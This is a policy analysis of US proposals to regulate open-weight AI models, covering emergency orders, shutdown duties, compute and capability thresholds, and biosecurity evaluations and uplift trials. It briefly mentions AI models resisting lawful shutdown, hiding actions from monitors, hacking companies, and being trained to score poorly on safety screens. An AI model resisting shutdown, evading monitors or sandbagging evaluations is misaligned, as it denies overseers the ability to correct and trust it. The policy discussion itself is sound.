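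Even that evaluator would not apply a fixed ceiling, because precautions are acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A company could therefore defend an open release by citing how researchers, hospitals and startups would use the weights. The evaluator could recommend changes but could not itself stop the release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

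The definition of catastrophic risk also affects the baseline for an open model. It uses the same harm threshold as California's SB 53 but excludes risk from information that is already public in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A textbook would count as a source, but an older open-weight model would not, so the baseline would not rise with each new open-weight release.

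But another part of the same definition weakens this protection. For weapons, it counts only assistance "that is not publicly available" and does not repeat the exception for AI models. If a rival's open model already brought novices to eleven steps, Millrace could argue that most of Heron's help was publicly available. The exception suggests that Congress did not intend this reading, but a court or the Commerce Department would have to decide.

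### Emergency orders against a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular "means or channels of access", or depend on whether the developer had certain safeguards in place. The secretary could let Millrace sell hosted access to Heron but forbid it to publish the model's weights. This power is the closest the July text comes to a capability ceiling, though the bill does not specify any capabilities that would justify an order.

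The secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before completing the full written finding that a final order requires. The provisional order would take effect when officials served it on the company. The company could ask for a hearing but could not go to court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding before each period ended.

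These limits protect companies from an indefinite shutdown on weak evidence, but they suit hosted models better than open ones. After a provisional order lapses, the bill bars a second one against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and the secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect. If officials later found new evidence against a hosted model, they could still make the company switch it off. But if an order against Heron's release lapsed for even a day, Millrace could publish the weights, and no later order could retrieve them. To keep Heron private, the secretary would have to find an imminent risk about four times a year.

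Under the bill, an order covering a model also applies to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of it, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them. If officials served an order on Millrace the day after publication, Millrace would have to take down its copy. A hosting site that worked with Millrace to keep distributing the file might also be violating the order. A stranger who downloaded Heron the day before the order was served could fine-tune it alone without violating the order.

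The emergency power would therefore work on an open model only if officials knew about the danger before release. The July text gives them some ways to find out. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Very large ones would also have evaluators who could raise the alarm. But no developer would have to notify the government before publishing weights. A rule requiring even 30 days' notice would close much of this gap.

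### Why a shutdown duty fails on downloaded copies

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with a model that has already gone wrong. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Lieu is a California Democrat, and his cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is a Texas Republican.

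The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. If the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to use these controls. Such incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing unintended goals. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

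A company is covered if it operates a covered model or a system that incorporates one, earns at least $500 million a year from it, and offers it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". A download link does not seem similar, because programming interfaces and hosted services both leave the model on the company's own machines. A company that only publishes weights may also earn little from them directly. Millrace, with $200 million in revenue, would be exempt in any case.

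The bill would require Homeland Security to update its definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. Officials could use that factor to include publishers of open weights or to exempt them. The current definition might also cover a large cloud company that hosts somebody else's open model, if the company earned enough money from it. A shutdown order could then stop the cloud company's copy, which might be the one most people used.

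But publishers would have no way to comply even if they were included, because downloaded copies run on other people's hardware. A developer could build a remote off switch into the software that runs the weights, but users could load the weights into other software that lacks one.

California's legislature faced this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies held by other people, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the rule. The final version defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model and the operation of any model or derivative "controlled by a developer". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

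With that limit, the developer of an open model could comply by switching off its own servers, even though downloaded copies would keep running. Without the limit, no developer could legally have published the weights of a covered model, because nobody can guarantee that other people's copies will be shut down. The rule would have banned large open models regardless of their capabilities. SB 1047 dealt with dangerous releases in a separate provision, which barred a developer from making a covered model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. That provision could have worked for open weights because it applied before their release.

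Lieu's argument for the Kill Switch Act concerned hosted systems. In an August 6 television interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he said Congress had to pass it this year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. A shutdown duty is a reasonable response to those incidents, but it would be a mistake to count it as protection against a dangerous open model.

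### The Senate negotiations

During the summer and fall, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated over a broader safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

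Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were meeting a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. They do not appear to have published a text, so the public cannot tell whether publishing weights would count as a release that the government could block.

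An undefined duty of care could affect open models very differently depending on who enforces it. A strict official might decide that it is unreasonable to publish a model that can help make a pathogen if anyone can remove its refusals for a few hundred dollars. A lenient one might consider it enough that the company trained the model to refuse and warned users not to misuse it. Timing would also matter, because a demand for proof made after publication can lead to a penalty but cannot prevent the release.

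The talks had run into trouble even before these details came out. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described disputes over how far the bill should go, but still considered it the most likely vehicle for action this year. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. In early December, Hashim and colleagues listed the three serious frontier AI bills, none of which came from these negotiations.

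### Anthropic's draft and other autumn proposals

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

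Anthropic's June framework gave lawmakers the option of letting an agency act alone or requiring it to go to court. The leaked draft requires it to go to court. This would delay action against a hosted model, but the company could limit access in the meantime. To stop the release of an open model, the government would have to learn about the danger, prepare a case and get an order before the developer published. Unless the law also made the developer wait, it could publish before the government got the order.

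Other proposals from the fall include a framework from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and a bill for an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, compared with 30 days in Executive Order 14409's voluntary review. The board's access would help with open weights only if it came before publication, and the board would still need the authority to stop a release it found seriously dangerous. A September bill took the opposite approach from a ceiling by promoting American open models, though Congress could support open models in general and still restrict a few.

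### The stricter bills of December

On December 4, Hashim and colleagues described two new proposals as the strongest so far. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

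Unlike the Risk Evaluation Act, both proposals would attach a consequence to failing the test. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and let the commerce secretary block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Schiff's licensing system would revive Romney's idea from 2024. The Transformer article does not discuss how either proposal treats open weights. If their definitions of release include publication, as the FRONTIER Act's does, either could work as a release gate, because the decision would come while the developer still had the only copy.

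The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This could deter open releases even without an order from the secretary. A company that publishes weights cannot monitor or correct downloaded copies, so its legal risk would depend on whether the law held it responsible for versions that others had modified.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Based on the British estimate of how far open models lag, open models would probably match the cyber capability of today's best closed models well before then. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but without the standards and evaluators that the rest of the law was supposed to provide.

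Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. It still lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Hashim and colleagues say Democrats will control.

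## Choosing which models must be tested: compute, spending and capability

The bills in Congress set thresholds for training compute or its cost, which determine which models are examined at all. Seriously testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes specialists, volunteers and weeks of work, and developers publish too many models for each to be tested this way.

A trigger therefore has to be easy to check, and ideally a developer should know whether a model must be tested before paying to train it. Any trigger will make mistakes, and selecting a harmless model only means some weeks of delay and the price of a test, while missing a dangerous one can let the developer publish weights that nobody can recall. This is a reason to set the trigger lower for open weights than for closed ones, though the bills in Congress use the same number for both.

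### Estimating training compute

Most current triggers use training compute, which anyone can estimate from two facts about a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

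Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay on export controls. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so training one of this size on this much text takes 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations.

A sparse model uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token, and the compute estimate counts only that fraction. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, though it may have several hundred billion parameters in total, all of which a user has to download. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, and a possible breakdown for the invented model Heron.

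| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense example | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Sparse example | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Heron | 1 trillion | 50 trillion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

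The sparse model trains on more text than the dense one with about an eighth of the compute. It would need more than 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. DeepSeek built R1, the model that changed the American debate in January 2025, by training V3 further. That extra training would have needed twice as much compute as V3's original run to bring the total to even 10^25, so R1 could well have fallen below every general compute threshold then in use.

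### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made 10^26 operations the standard American threshold for training compute. Companies that used more than that to train a model had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

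The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against these uses, which is the right approach for open weights. But developers cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will have these abilities, so the reporting duty relied on compute.

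Both figures were provisional. The order required the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, which partly addresses Kratsios's complaint that governments find compute thresholds hard to revise. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before regular updating had been properly tested.

The European Union set a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than that to carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). Of the two example models, only the dense one would exceed it.

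Proposals for international agreements vary far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest would regulate training above 10^22 operations and prohibit it above 10^24, so nobody could legally train either example. Two others would regulate training from 10^25 and allow it up to 10^27. These proposals reflect disagreement about how much AI development to permit, which no measurement of danger could settle.

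### The January 2025 export rule

A week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created export category 4E091, the first American export control on model weights. Companies would need a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories would be exempt if they met security conditions.

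BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It also noted that developers fix a compute budget before they start training. It chose 10^26 because models below that level were already available around the world, so controls on them would not work, and because government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. The figure was roughly double the largest training runs of the time, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so BIS had in effect drawn the line just above the existing frontier. The rule cited no test showing that danger begins at 10^26, though the experts' forecast may have been reasonable.

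The rule exempted published weights, in line with BIS's usual treatment of published technology. BIS also argued that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. It knew of no open-weight model above 10^26, and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Its examples of the benefits were small research groups studying safety and cyber defense, small companies building translation tools, and governments examining the models for themselves. Officials would keep monitoring the risks, as NTIA had recommended.

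If Millrace kept Heron closed, it would need a license to send the weights to a company based in Brazil, and BIS would presume denial. BIS's reason for being this strict was that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might have the model's full abilities permanently. Yet the exemption would have let Millrace publish the same weights for everyone, including that group, without a license. The argument that no open model was yet that powerful held in January 2025, but the exemption had no upper limit.

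Another problem, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Washington think tank CSIS, was that the rule gave countries outside the favored group a reason to turn to open models. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, but it exempted models whose weights the companies published.

### A threshold that rises with open models

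The rule's threshold for closed models was designed to rise as open models improved. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained that closed models less powerful than the best open one would be exempt from the controls even if they exceeded 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

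The rule did this by converting capability back into compute. Officials would find the most advanced published model, using an aggregate of common benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it takes to train a model that capable. The control applied above that number or 10^26, whichever was higher. Suppose another company, American or Chinese, publishes a model called Kestrel, and matching its scores takes 4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, and Millrace can export Heron, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, without a license.

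The conversion works badly when the best open model is efficient. Suppose Kestrel beats Heron but took only 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Heron should then be exempt from export controls under the bureau's reasoning. But Perkins Coie read the text as referring to the minimum number of operations needed to match the best open model. On that reading, the threshold would stay at 10^26 because 5 × 10^24 operations were enough for Kestrel, and Heron would remain controlled. Officials could have avoided the problem by comparing the two models' scores directly.

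A floating threshold makes sense for export licenses, which are meant to keep a capability from people who lack it. It would be riskier as a trigger for testing open releases. Like a marginal-risk ceiling, it would rise with each stronger release, and models below it would go untested even if they had dangerous skills that common benchmarks do not measure.

The rule never took practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that officials were told not to enforce it. BIS sent a final rule to formally repeal it to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Category 4E091 therefore seems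 to have remained in the regulations, unenforced, for at least ten months after the announcement.

### What compute fails to measure

BIS chose compute as its measure based on evidence that performance improves with more computing when a model's architecture is fixed. But developers keep changing architectures and training methods. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given skill each year, a skill that initially took 10^26 operations would take about 1.3 × 10^25 three years later. A fixed threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this erosion as the most widely discussed threat to governing AI through compute.

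Distillation opens a larger gap, because a small model can inherit abilities that a large one needed far more compute to acquire. Suppose a startup trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of Heron's output. By the 6ND estimate, this takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. Generating the text with Heron takes another 10^25, at about two operations per Heron parameter for each token. The startup's model therefore exceeds the threshold only if the law counts the operations used to generate the text. The AI Diffusion rule counted later training such as fine-tuning but excluded "the collection and curation" of training data, and a company could have argued that generating text was a form of collection.

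Users can also improve a model's results by using more compute when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough run-time compute. His figures are illustrative and he reports no experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a better measure that adds the logarithms of training and run-time compute, each with a weight. If the two weights are equal, a hundredfold increase in run-time compute would make up for a training run one hundredth the size. For open-weight models, officials would have to assume a figure for run-time compute.

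A compute threshold set for general models can miss specialist biology models, which take much less compute to train. Training a biology model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence needs 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is just over the threshold Biden's order set for biology models and about one eight-hundredth of its general threshold. None of the three bills with published texts sets a similar lower threshold for biology models. The one in the order applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could have avoided it by mixing in enough ordinary text.

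These gaps make compute a weaker trigger, but still a useful one. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds still work as a first screen for models that might be highly capable, and Heron shows why. A company that uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a general model probably expects it to be among the best in the world. However, a model below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

### Spending and revenue

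A spending test has much the same gaps as a compute test, and some of its own. DeepSeek-V3's final training run reportedly cost $5.6 million for 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $2 an hour, excluding earlier research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* puts Llama 3.1 405B at 31 million hours, which would cost about $62 million at the same rate. Both costs are below the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, although Llama's training compute is well above the European threshold.

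Whether a model crosses a spending threshold also depends on accounting. If the hourly price of chips doubled, Llama would cost $124 million and cross the threshold without any change in the model. A law would have to specify whether a company that owns its chips should use the market rental price or its own costs. A fixed dollar threshold also loosens faster over time than a fixed compute threshold, because better training methods loosen both, while cheaper computation loosens only the dollar threshold.

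Revenue tests measure whether a company can afford compliance. They make sense for requiring annual audits and permanent safety staff, which could ruin a small firm, but they are a poor way to decide whether to test a model before its weights are released. This is why Anthropic's scope test would not cover Heron.

### Capability as the trigger

Officials could instead select models by what they can do. The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is the main federal example, and Axios reported that the process would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. A capability trigger can cover a startup's distilled model or an efficient Chinese one, because it doesn't depend on how a model was made. It also exempts a mediocre model even if its developer spent heavily on it.

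The main drawback of a capability threshold is that someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short automated screen could keep the cost down, with human trials only for models that score well. But developers would learn the result only after paying for the training run, and they could train a model to score poorly on the screen. A general benchmark would also miss a biology model that cannot hold a conversation, so the screen would need a separate test for each danger.

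Each kind of trigger affects small developers differently:

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main models missed | Burden on a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distilled, efficient and specialist models | A short calculation |
| Cost of computing | Before training, approximately | The same, and models trained on cheap chips | Spending records and possible disputes over prices |
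| Revenue or research budget | From annual accounts | Dangerous models from small companies | Almost none below the threshold |
| Capability screen | After training | Models with skills outside the screen | Running the screen on every covered model |

The calculation is harder for the many small companies that only fine-tune other people's models. If a startup uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune Heron for legal work, the total is still 3 × 10^26, and a law that counts the total would treat the startup like Millrace. The AI Diffusion rule avoided this by exempting models built on published weights if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, with a higher allowance in some cases. Even the lower allowance was generous, at four times the compute used to train the sparse example. A testing law could set a much smaller allowance for ordinary fine-tuning and withhold it from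 anyone adding specialist biological data.

How lawmakers combine the triggers matters as much as the numbers. Anthropic joins compute and spending with "and", which shortens the list because a model must meet both conditions. Joining compute and capability with "or" would lengthen it by including some models that one trigger alone would miss. To protect the smallest developers, the law could require the capability screen only above a low compute floor, such as 10^24 for general models and 10^23 for biological ones. The sparse example would then get a quick screen, while a university's model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, at 8.4 × 10^22, would need no testing. The startup's distilled model, at 9 × 10^23, would still fall just below the floor unless the law counted the compute used to produce its training text.

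## Where a biological ceiling would be set

Whatever trigger lawmakers choose, a ceiling also needs a capability threshold for the models it selects. For biology, the most developed thresholds are in the safety policies of companies that keep their strongest models closed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists help with biological weapons among the capability thresholds in these policies. The thresholds differ in whom the model would help and in whether the weapon would be known or new.

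### Help for novices and help for experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. It compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as new models appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for "non-novel" weapons, which covers significant help in making or obtaining one and then using it. In these policies, a novice is someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering in Anthropic's example. NTIA's example grid started lower, with the average adult. Biden's 2023 order referred to non-experts, and *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* refers to amateurs.

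Both companies' policies allow the developer to release a model above the novice line if its safeguards are strong enough. An open-weight release cannot guarantee such safeguards, so the line works as a ceiling for open models. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution. Under its own policy, OpenAI could sell access to that system but could hardly have published the weights.

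OpenAI's "Critical" threshold sets a higher line. A model meets it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Anthropic revised its own higher threshold in May 2026. The earlier text covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under the new text, the model has to replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, and the weapon has to be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model that only made a competent team faster would probably not qualify.

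*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on two recent tests that bear on the expert line. In the first, two leading experts in pandemic science tried a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards and found it weak at coming up with new threats. They deliberately used simple prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge would, so a determined expert might have got more out of it. The second test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks the model could carry out alone. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

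The novice threshold is lower and would block a model first, but models may not help novices the most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A model could therefore pass a test that used only beginners and still be dangerous when used by a biology graduate.

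### What question tests have found

The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), covers laboratory methods and how to diagnose failed experiments, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the version now in use, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

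In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, so it did not treat outscoring virologists as proof that a model could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3 in adversarial tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, even with web browsing, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

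CAISI does not appear to have published a biological evaluation of an open-weight model. The most recent broad comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The report's comparison table covers 13 open models, many of them Chinese, and its human reference is a score at or above that of a typical expert.

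| Test | Questions | Human reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 on routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 research problems with written answers | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 on virology methods | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 on work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

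All 13 models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, and the lowest scored 48.3 percent. Beam's first place means little because five models finished within a point of each other, and chance could easily move a score on 100 questions by five points.

Reflection AI also gave the models tasks that used software tools and ten DNA sequences. In one, the model had to divide a sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble, and 11 of the 13 models managed this for every sequence at least once in three tries. In a harder task, the model had to get a sequence past screening software and still recover the original. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2 percent and Beam 27.9 percent. Nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores do not show that a real supplier would have missed the sequences.

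Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models. The scores support that rating, since people can already download several models that score as well or better. But the rating only compares Beam with those models, and the whole group could still be too capable. All 13 models might be rated differently against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

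Beam might also fall outside the bills in Congress that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND estimate, a thirtieth of that threshold. Four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips would have added to the total, possibly by a large amount.

### Trials with people

*Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes a 2025 Anthropic uplift trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 had average scores 2.53 times as high as those without it, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The trial graded only written plans, and a plan that scores well may still fail in the laboratory.

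*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, one of two trials of novices published in February 2026, also found a large effect on tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI models scored 27.7 percent on the VCT, compared with 5.1 percent for novices who had only the internet. On the pathogen test they scored 41.3 percent, compared with 10.4 percent. The paper's main result is that the models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this appears to be an odds ratio, because overall accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly 3.4 times.

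The other trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory and had a very different result. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave a randomly chosen half of them the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. The rest had the internet without AI. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and assessed samples without knowing which group had produced them.

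Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent).

The models still seem to have helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range extends from a reduction in success to a benefit about as large as the one in Anthropic's planning trial. It is wide because few people finished. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

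### Why tests and laboratory trials disagree

One reason is that text is a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices also have trouble recognizing a wrong answer or knowing what to ask next. Experts write benchmark questions and include technical details that a beginner might not think to mention. Even on computer tasks, the novices in the other trial did worse than the models did alone.

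The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses chat logs and laboratory notebooks to reexamine one step of the Active Site trial, choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the original count implied.

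The reanalysis, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. But models are still far from reliable at this kind of work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open and closed models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published laboratory protocols during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 percent of the available points, and the other models earned between 34.1 and 47.1 percent.

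A biological ceiling should ultimately rest on laboratory trials, because it is meant to limit what people can physically make. But regulators could not run a trial for every release. Active Site published its results six months after its trial ended, and by then newer models had replaced the ones it tested. A small trial that finds no effect is also weak evidence of safety, so a rule would have to specify whether the developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it dangerous.

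Question tests take only hours to run, but they can no longer separate the models a regulator might block from those it would allow, because every open model in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts on the pathogen test. A regulator could still use them to clear weak models and test stronger ones in a computer-based trial with both novices and biology graduates. It could also hold a laboratory trial, perhaps once a year, to check how well the other tests predict laboratory work.

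The regulator would also have to decide whether to count steps or completions. The invented line for Heron, Millrace's model, is ten of twenty steps. In the Active Site trial, participants with AI got further than those without it but did not finish more often, so a line based on steps could block a model that one based on completion would allow. Counting steps seems better for a cautious rule, because it gives more information from the same number of people, and someone who gets most of the way in eight weeks might finish with more time.

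### Specialist models and hazardous data

Biological design tools are models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. They can predict what a sequence will do or propose a new one, which is useful for designing drugs but could also help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 review, contrasted design tools, which could create new information, with language models, which mostly spread information that is already widely available. Few design tools had more than 10 billion parameters at the time, so NTIA wanted officials to consider sufficiently capable ones of any size.

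Trials with novices provide almost no evidence about biological design tools, whose users usually have scientific training. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers of less advanced models, does not let developers assume a model is safe if it was specially trained on biological data, and adds that design tools may need further evaluation. The 10^23 trigger in Biden's order only determined which developers of such models had to report. A ceiling would also need a threshold for what a design tool can do.

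Academic groups often publish the weights of their design tools. One example is Evo, a seven-billion-parameter DNA model released in 2024. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned it on data from a class of viruses that infect humans, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that NTIA quoted. These viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists routinely use them. But the center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

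Retraining Evo required the weights and the virus data, both of which were public. The government could leave the weights open and restrict the most hazardous data, such as measurements of how changes to a pathogen affect its spread. Approved researchers could still use that data, and nearly all other biological data would remain open. Developers could keep publishing design tools, because people who downloaded them would lack the data to make them dangerous. The rule would also affect foreign developers who rely on American data.

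Published data, like released model weights, cannot be recalled, so data controls would work best on the results of new experiments, which agencies could restrict as a condition of funding. They would do less about pathogens that scientists have already described in detail. There is little public evidence yet on how well data controls would work.

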